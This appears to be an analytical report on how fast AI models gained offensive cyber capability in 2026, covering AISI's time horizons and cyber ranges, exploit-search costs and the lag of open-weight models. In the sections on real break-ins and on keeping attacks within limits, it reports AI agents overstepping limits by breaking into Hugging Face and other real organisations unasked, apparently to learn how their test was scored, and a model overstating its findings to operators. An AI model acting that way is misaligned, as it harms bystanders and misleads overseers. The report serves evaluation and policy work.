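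More spending improves results on some tasks but not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed attempts by AI agents to estimate how they would have scored with a smaller budget. On Cybench, success rose with spending, though unevenly. On a test of defensive work, more spending brought no meaningful improvement, and the model with the best score used less than some of the others. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with exploits. If that is right, extra money will lengthen horizons for attack tasks faster than for many other kinds of work.

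### An index measured in months

Epoch AI measured the pace by combining about fifteen cyber tests into one index, without using how long tasks take people. It estimated the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together to compare models that took different tests. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI reports how far a model is ahead of the straight line that the best models had followed since early 2025.

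Mythos Preview arrived about 7 months earlier than expected (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about 3 months earlier (1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap.

An index of this kind is less affected by saturation, because harder tests can still distinguish between models when older ones no longer do. Mythos had nearly reached the maximum score on Cybench and on CyberGym, in which a model must crash real programs by exploiting 1,507 known flaws. Much of its lead on the index came from newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI also adjusted for tasks that no model could be expected to solve, and found that the exact adjustment for ExploitGym hardly affected its result.

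The index has three limitations, though. Some of its tests allow a single attempt, while others count any success in eight or sixteen attempts. It mostly measures exploitation, because Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities in source code. It also includes scores from both AISI and Lyptus, so its agreement with their results is only partly independent.

### A forecast from September 2025

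AISI illustrates its method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with 2.5 million tokens per task. Someone who knew AISI's doubling times might have used that horizon to predict when a model would handle eight-hour tasks at the same success rate.

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would take 23 months, until August 2027. At 8 months per doubling, it would take 39 months, until early 2029. But by May 2026 Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's eight-hour tasks every time. The capability appears to have come 15 months ahead of the faster trend and more than two and a half years ahead of the slower one.

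This comparison makes the surprise look bigger than it was. Sonnet 4.5 may well have been weaker at hacking than the best model of its day, and AISI doesn't say whether it was on the trend line for the best models. If another model already had a horizon of 32 minutes, one doubling had already happened, and the faster forecast moves to about April 2027.

However, a better starting point would explain only part of the surprise. To reach eight hours by May 2026 on the 4.7-month trend, the best model in September 2025 would have needed a horizon of more than two and a half hours at the 80% level. AISI had estimated the best horizon in mid-2025 at over an hour at the easier 50% level.

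The end point is also a problem, because solving six tasks is not the same as having an eight-hour horizon. AISI's later estimate of roughly 2 hours for the best models, with the same budget, is probably a fairer comparison. Going from 16 minutes to 2 hours takes 2.9 doublings, which the 4.7-month trend would have completed in November 2026. AISI published the figure in July, and at least some of the models behind it came out in the spring, so they were about half a year early. That is a large error for a forecast less than a year old. The estimate is approximate because the two horizons come from different fits, but it agrees well with Epoch AI's figures of 3 months for GPT-5.5 and 7 months for Mythos.

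### Turning a doubling time into a date

The error in such a forecast grows with the number of doublings left to reach the target. Assuming 8 months per doubling instead of 4.7 delays the forecast date by about three months for a capability one doubling away, and by more than 16 months for one five doublings away. A doubling time is therefore quite useful for planning the next half-year, but much less useful for predicting the year in which AI will do work that takes an expert a month.

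The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. A low rate is enough when searching for flaws, but even 80% may be too low for an intruder who must stay hidden. With k = 1 in the formula above, a model with a 2-hour horizon at 80% has an 8-hour horizon at 50%, and it would succeed 1% of the time on tasks of about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Real results may not follow the curve that far, but the curve helps explain how Mythos could sometimes produce exploits that professionals expected to take weeks.

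Many important capabilities don't have an obvious task length. BUSBY's median of 22 days per exploit is about 125 working hours, ten times the longest task in AISI's suite. Breaking into a company also involves different work from solving a long puzzle, and models don't improve at both equally. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only as good as the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks.

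Progress comes in steps rather than following the smooth curve from month to month. A model's abilities stay roughly the same after its release, until another release raises the record. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, according to Epoch AI. A new trend based on the April jump alone would have predicted a much larger improvement. Release dates can also mislead, because AISI got stronger results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from the one it tested first.

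AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that it doesn't show when AI will reach a particular threshold. Peters considers "legibility" the main value of horizon plots, because an official can understand what it means for a model to complete a six-minute attack task half the time. These plots are enough for premise 3, since every estimate of the doubling time is under ten months, including the one that starts in 2019, and those that start in 2024 or later are all under six.

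AISI has had trouble forecasting progress even with its own data. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it spent five months building a harder simulated network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December 2026 it announced that two had, though no human defenders were watching the network. According to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* from CursDeGuvernare, AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

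## From single exploits to whole intrusions

According to Smeets, a state's cyber force needs five things, and exploits are only one of them. If he is right, a model could get the top score on every test of exploit writing and still be no substitute for an intelligence agency.

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to testing a whole intrusion. In April 2026, the best model sometimes got through a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models could get through a much better protected one every time, although no security team was there to stop them.

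### Thirty-two steps to a database

AISI's most-used range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses the range's results, divides the attack into 32 steps and nine milestones. The model must map the network, exploit weak programs, steal logins and work out what unfamiliar software does.

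The model works from a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in AISI's narrow tests. The scaffold condenses earlier work as it goes, because no model can process that much text at once.

No model finished the range until April 2026, when Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. By May, a later version of the same model had finished it in six of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because two equally good models would show a gap as wide as six to three by chance in more than a third of such comparisons.

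GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on isolated puzzles, solving 71.4% of the hardest group in AISI's set of 95 capture-the-flag tasks, according to The Decoder. Mythos did better on The Last Ones, but the difference is small enough to be luck.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a plant. The later version of Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

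Both ranges were much easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be. Experts had arranged the vulnerabilities in a sequence that led to the goal, so a path always existed, and the model started with access to the network. AISI acknowledges that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. A model could keep trying things until something worked, and a failed attempt used up only tokens. The results are good evidence that Mythos could plan and sustain a long attack, but not that it could do so against active defenders.

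### A network with no planted route

AISI designed Zero Energy to remove some of these advantages. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that nobody planted a route to the goal. The designers therefore didn't know whether or how the network could be broken into.

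The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network has separate parts for corporate work, management and research, each with its own directory of accounts and permissions. Companies divide networks this way so that an intruder who takes over one part does not automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated machine for sensitive work, and the computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run security software that looks for attacks.

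The models started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told them to obtain the stored, scrambled password for the main administrator account in the research part of the network, which would give them control of the Windows machines there. It gave them no hints.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs in which the model completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
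| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

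Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty. But Zero Energy is a single network, and the runs can't show how often the same model would get through a different one. The range is also no longer much use for comparing the strongest models by success rate, because both Astra models succeed every time and differ only in time and cost.

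A smaller improvement in reliability at each step could help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra never did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that on short, separate network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 94% of the time on average, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time. Small differences per step compound over an intrusion, as they do in exploit development. A model that got each step right 94% of the time would finish only about 5% of 50-step runs if it had no second tries. Real intrusions allow second tries, so compounding is only part of the explanation.

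The Astra models may also have gained a new kind of skill. According to AISI's technical report, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range.

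Models had less reason to behave like this on the older ranges, where they could succeed by finding planted flaws. Some of the new behaviour may therefore come from the new test. But the test can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and never solved it.

### What made Zero Energy easier

The most awkward problem with the result is that AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had meant to test whether a model could get in from outside, but in effect tested what it could do once partly inside. It plans to tighten the separation between parts of the network and test the two starting positions separately.

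This matters less than it might seem, because getting a first foothold is often the easier part of a real attack. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, for example, used a leaked password. The Astra models did not have even a leaked password. Still, AISI's December result is not evidence that the models could break into a similar company from the internet.

The lack of a security team matters more. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disconnected suspicious computers or reset stolen passwords. The models could take as long as they needed, and GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days. A capable security team might have interrupted such a run on the first day.

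AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps stored login secrets in an isolated area so that an intruder who controls a machine can't simply read them. Intruders commonly use stolen logins to get from one machine to the next, so this protection might have blocked some routes or slowed them down. The machines also had no security updates from September 2026 or later. That is realistic for many companies, but a careful one would keep its machines more up to date.

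Other differences from a real company could make the test easier or harder. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for at least some of their logins and security. It has no real employees who could fall for a fake email or notice that a computer is behaving strangely. It also lacks the forgotten old machines that build up in most networks and give attackers an easy way in. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, an Infosecurity Magazine report, notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

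AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A lab can run its own model without any safeguards, so this setup is the right one for judging what the lab itself could do. The safeguards make a big difference for an outsider who wants to misuse the public version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

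In *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the results a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI has good reasons for this, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve its performance, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. However, the router mistake and the missing protections made the models look stronger than they would have in the test AISI intended. The results are a floor for what the models can do on that network, but calling them conservative for hardened companies in general goes too far.

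Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but wrote that it does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some British companies' networks, given the usual level of security at British companies.

### Break-ins at real organisations

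The best-documented use of AI by a state came before any of these range results. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did most of the technical work, but people chose the targets and decided when an attack should move to its next stage. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found, so its operators had to check its claims.

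A success rate of a few in 30 is better than it sounds, because the operators were attacking real targets with a much weaker model than Mythos or Astra. The campaign is evidence that a model can be useful in espionage long before it can do the whole job. It is much weaker evidence about what a private lab could do, because an experienced group supplied the judgement that the model lacked.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone directing the attack. Hugging Face was not part of the test. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

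AISI had its own incident later that month while testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October AISI described part of this as a supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5, meaning the model targeted software that other people would install. Claude models had also got into the networks of three organisations during security tests, CursDeGuvernare reports. AISI later ran Zero Energy without an internet connection.

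These incidents are evidence that the range results extend beyond simulations. Models acting without human direction broke into real organisations that had not been set up as test targets. But nobody knows how many other organisations the agents could have broken into. The Hugging Face attack also involved hundreds of agents, and they went after something they had found useful themselves. A spy, by contrast, has to get into the one organisation that has what his government wants, and it may be much better defended.

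By early December, the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had also suffered what The Jakarta Post calls AI-assisted attacks. The British attack took some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services offline for days, according to Engadget. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a model drafting a convincing email to a model running the whole attack, so we can infer little from these cases about how independently the models worked.

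### Staying hidden

Spies often need to stay in a network for months, reading messages as people write them. None of AISI's published range results measures this ability. Each run ends when the model reaches the goal, and there is no penalty for activity that defenders could detect.

An intrusion is much harder to sustain the longer it has to stay hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 1% chance of being noticed on any given day. The intruder has an 86% chance of lasting 15 days, but only about a 16% chance of lasting six months. For an even chance of lasting six months, the daily risk would have to be below 0.4%. A method that works for a quick theft can therefore be useless for long-term spying.

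Irregular has the most direct evidence on stealth, and it favours the sceptics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on Irregular's evasion tasks, which test whether a model can avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. Over the same model generation, the average score on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones.

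The flat evasion score could be misleading. If about half of the tasks were nearly impossible and the rest fairly easy, two models with quite different abilities could both score about 50%. A lab might also improve evasion quickly if it built good practice tasks, but these would be difficult to build because they need realistic defenders.

The July incidents don't settle the matter either. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, and AISI's security team detected the data leaving its systems. But we don't hear about intrusions that nobody notices, and these agents may not have been trying to hide. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, so they had at least gone unnoticed by the people running the test.

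Some attackers can rely on speed instead of stealth. A model that needs 15 hours to take over a network could start on a Friday evening and steal a company's designs or plant ransomware before anyone returns to the office on Monday. AISI likewise writes that an attacker must avoid or "outpace" the defenders. A lack of stealth therefore limits espionage much more than it limits theft, extortion or sabotage.

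### Targets, secrets and machinery

State operators also have to decide whom to attack. That requires knowing which ministry or supplier holds a secret, and whether the secret is worth the risk of being caught. AISI makes this decision for the models by giving them a goal. A model could probably help a good deal with research on possible targets, but the final choice is political, and a private company would have to make it without a government's information or legal authority.

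The information an agency steals is useless until somebody has found the important parts and judged whether they are true. The ranges don't test this, since the goal is to obtain a database or a password. This gap is probably the smallest, because language models already sort, translate and summarise large amounts of text well. Anthropic reported that in the 2025 campaign Claude had sorted stolen data by its likely value. Trust is the harder problem, because an analyst can't use a report if the model may have invented part of it.

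Physical sabotage is further from what the tests cover. Mythos's three successes on Cooling Tower show that a model can complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which critics could not have assumed in early 2026. But an attack like Stuxnet depends on detailed knowledge of one plant, and probably on similar equipment to practise on. A state also has to limit the damage, since an attack on a power grid could cut off a hospital or draw in another country.

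Keeping an attack within limits may be getting harder as models improve. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something no one had asked for. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A commander would not want a human team that sometimes attacked bystanders because doing so looked useful. Attackers who don't care about bystanders have less reason to worry, so this weakness restrains responsible governments more than it protects the public.

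### How much of a state's ability

By April 2026 Mythos had largely reached state level at finding zero-days and building exploits, with exceptions such as remote attacks on Linux. The range results also provide evidence about covert operations, but they cover only the technical work inside a network. The evidence that models can stay covert is poor, and the one relevant score barely changed between two generations of models.

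Smeets's five requirements lead to a similar conclusion. A lab with such a model has the exploits, and the Astra models could build many of their own tools during an attack. The model can also replace much of the specialist labour, though not the people who choose targets and take responsibility. The attacker would still need infrastructure, such as servers that nobody can trace back to them, and an organisation that can run operations for years.

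An existing intelligence agency already has those things, so it would gain the most from a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. A private lab would have to build them, and AISI's results give no evidence that it could do so in months, but it could carry out a short, noisy attack without most of them. A lab would therefore come closest to matching a state in a quick theft from an organisation whose network nobody monitors at night, and would fall furthest short in long-term spying.

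In May, AISI said it was working on adding active defences to its ranges. The most informative version would have a human security team defend a network like Zero Energy, let the team disconnect the model whenever they spotted it, and record how long the model lasted.

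## What another lab needs, and how soon others caught up

Anthropic and OpenAI built nearly all the models behind the results so far. Premise 4 is that another lab with enough money could match them, and premise 5 is that the finished system would be cheap to run.

Training a general frontier model is very expensive. Further training in security work seems to cost far less, and running the finished model on somebody's code costs less than hiring people to do the same job. When people quote a single figure for the cost, they usually mean the cheapest of these.

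### Training the general model

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published what it spent on training Mythos or GPT-6 Astra, so the best available evidence is about how fast such costs grow. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the cost of the most advanced models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a company that needs two years to hire staff and secure chips would face a bill 4 to 12 times as large as when it started.

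Money alone may not buy the chips, either. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier models. They conclude that most states could run and adapt models trained elsewhere but could not train their own at the leaders' pace. Premise 4 is therefore plausible only for the few companies that already have the chips and experienced staff.

Those companies' customers help cover the cost of a general model because it writes software and answers questions. If premise 2 is right, the ability to write exploits comes with it. A government that wanted only the exploits would have no such customers to share the cost.

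A follower can also aim lower than the leaders. To match Mythos Preview, it only needs to reach the level of April 2026, no matter how much the best models have improved since. It can start from an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train, in which case the main question is how much further training can improve that model.

### What specialised training adds

OpenAI provides the most useful comparison. On 5 November 2026 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training in security work, to selected customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, the test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The general model, Astra, scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian technology site.

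GPT-5.6 Cyber, the specialised version of the older model, scored ten points lower than the general version of the newer one, Astra. Specialising Astra raised its score by about six points, or one seventh. If this is typical, a lab that put all its effort into hacking and neglected general progress would soon fall behind one that did the opposite.

Six points may even overstate the effect of the specialised training, because Astra refuses some requests and a refusal probably counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* lists fewer refusals as one aim of the specialised training for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Refusals can't explain the whole difference, though, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", as The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much security work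 was in Astra's own training. If there was a lot, the comparison understates what such training can do.

These percentages can't be reliably compared with the 17% that Mythos Preview reached in May, because OpenAI ran its own tests and may have allowed more time or used a better scaffold.

Specialising the model seems to have done more to keep it within permitted limits than to improve its skill. In tests with a tempting target outside the permitted area, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. But OpenAI's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that simulation may have closely resembled the test.

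The Chinese company Z.ai got much more out of further training, at least by its own figures. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both models have the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training", which is the training done after a model has learned from a huge amount of text. British and American government testers had scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

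Different people ran those two tests, so the true rise could be much smaller. Z.ai also started from a weaker model than OpenAI did, which left more room to improve. Still, a company that could double its score in two months without paying for a new base model would need far less than the budget for a frontier training run. Neither Z.ai nor OpenAI has published what this stage cost.

### A $1.2 million search

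The costs of running a search are much better documented. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 but produced no exploit that takes control of a machine. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in autumn 2026 is a better test of premise 5 because it was far larger and produced working exploits.

Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*, a German news report, describes the search stage by stage. OpenAI's agents examined a mid-October development version of the kernel and reported 2,308 suspected flaws. They reproduced 1,724 and wrote working exploits for 1,169. OpenAI then merged cases that shared a fix, which left 948. IBTimes Australia reported that 588 of these were previously unknown. OpenAI said the whole run cost about $1.21 million at the prices it charges customers.

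Including failed attempts, that comes to about $1,300 per exploit, or $2,100 if only previously unknown flaws count. At the salary Ablon and Bogart assumed, a specialist costs about $4,000 a week with overheads. To match the machine's cost, the specialist would have to find and exploit a new Linux flaw every two or three working days.

The bill leaves out the people who built the system and checked its results, but only a very large amount of labour would change the conclusion. Ablon and Bogart's figures imply about $30,000 of labour for each successful exploit. OpenAI's 588 new exploits would have cost that much each only if the company had needed nearly 80 person-years of work on top of the computing. On these figures, premise 5 holds for exploits of this kind.

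The exploits were less valuable than BUSBY's best, though. They let someone who can already run programs on a Linux machine take full control of it, but PCQuest (2026) notes that such flaws do not necessarily allow an attack over the internet. OpenAI also searched only one development version, while a paying client would want an exploit that works on many versions in daily use. Most of the Linux figures come from OpenAI alone, and outsiders had confirmed only a small part of the flaws by November. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* gives a slightly different number of reproduced flaws, 1,726.

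The Firefox results have better outside support. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. Mozilla had already searched the browser with several generations of frontier models, including Mythos. Brian Grinstead, a senior engineer at Firefox, said that GPT-6 Cyber also identified improvements to the browser's architecture. We can't tell how much of this came from a better model and how much from a longer search, but another company's model still found serious new flaws seven months after Mythos.

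### How much the scaffold contributes

Stanislav Fort of Aisle argues that most of a system's ability comes from its scaffold. If he is right, a lab could avoid most of the training cost. Some evidence supports him on finding flaws. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*, reports that the security company Tenzai won a three-month contest in the summer of 2026 using Z.ai's open-weight models. The contestants looked for vulnerabilities in live networks belonging to banks, airlines and government agencies, and the contest had also become a place to test Claude and GPT models.

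Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that tests by the company Semgrep also put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Anthropic's Claude at targeted flaw-finding. The article's headline, that GLM-5.2 "matched Mythos", is true for this one task at most. The contest is also indirect evidence, because Tenzai may have won through its scaffold, the skill of its staff or the number of attempts that a cheap model let them make.

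To separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, a test must change one and keep the other the same. Glazunov and Brand kept GPT-4 Turbo and added tools, which greatly raised its score. Anthropic kept its scaffold and replaced Opus 4.6 with Mythos, which wrote far more Firefox exploits.

These results suggest that a model can do little without basic tools, but once it has them, most of the progress in exploitation comes from the model. The scaffold can still make a marginal difference, as it did in GPT-5.5's only complete success on ExploitBench.

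Measuring how much the scaffold contributes would require testing a strong and a weak model, each with a simple and an elaborate scaffold, on the same budget and the same unseen targets. Without such a test, any percentage for the scaffold's share is a guess. But a lab trying to catch up need not worry much about the scaffold, since Anthropic has publicly described the simple one it uses.

### Sixteen days, then five months

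OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two models performed about equally well on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, with GPT-5.5 solving 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%.

GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished when Anthropic announced Mythos, because training a model of this size takes much longer than the 16 days OpenAI would have had to copy Mythos. The two companies reached a similar level independently, both with general-purpose models, which is better evidence for premise 4 than a quick copy would have been. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have found a trick that nobody else knew.

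Despite the draw, Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at developing exploits, and the ExploitBench results support this view.

OpenAI closed that gap over the following months. It reports that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed even the newer Mythos 5 in AISI's July results. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, where eWeek reports 78.0% for Mythos 5. OpenAI therefore needed about three months to catch up at network attacks and at most five at exploits.

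The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. noze points out that Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but models may also have learned about the original 41 flaws in training. If they did, the original version now overstates the ability of every recent model, including GLM-5.3.

### How AISI measures the open-weight lag

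Open-weight models matter most for the spread of the capability, because their makers can't take them back. AISI's first public estimate of how far these models trail the best closed ones came in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then looked for an earlier closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

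AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is older still. AISI estimated the overall lag of GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, so hacking ability didn't seem unusually hard to copy.

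A lag in months corresponds to a gap in ability. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind the leaders has a little over half their time horizon, and one seven months behind has a little over a third.

The estimate is limited because only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

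### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due later that month. The British and American institutes tested it together, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported on 23 July that Kimi K3 had finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, three months earlier. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

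It did much worse at exploits. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it could not run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. The best American models did so on an average of 20. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers, as a possible reason for the uneven results. A model trained this way will learn little about tasks that the rival model refuses to do, and exploit development is among the tasks that American companies restrict most. The White House has claimed that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model, but some AI experts are sceptical, according to Semafor's *View*, so this explanation is unproven.

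GLM-5.3 came closer a month later. Z.ai considered it so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then let anyone download the weights.

How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos depends on the test. Z.ai's launch figures for GLM-5.3, reported by eWeek, show that it exploited 130 flaws on ExploitGym with six hours per flaw, while Mythos 5 exploited 247. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

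The Straits Times also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Mythos Preview appeared just before mid-April, a little over four months before GLM-5.3 was announced. The gap was probably wider on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that used a somewhat different set.

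| Follower in 2026 | What it matched | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest puzzles | 16 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | about 3 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones | almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Finishing The Last Ones at all, as Mythos Preview first did | about 3 months |
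| GLM-5.3 | The leading American systems on cyber tasks | about 4 months |

Anthropic estimated in April that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, according to Krishnan, who thought it would happen sooner. He was right about OpenAI, which needed five months at most. The forecast has held up better for open-weight models. GLM-5.3 was close after four months, but no open-weight model in these results clearly equals Mythos at exploits.

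### The price of being slightly behind

Many attackers may get better value from an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best models. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times DeepSeek's 28 cents.

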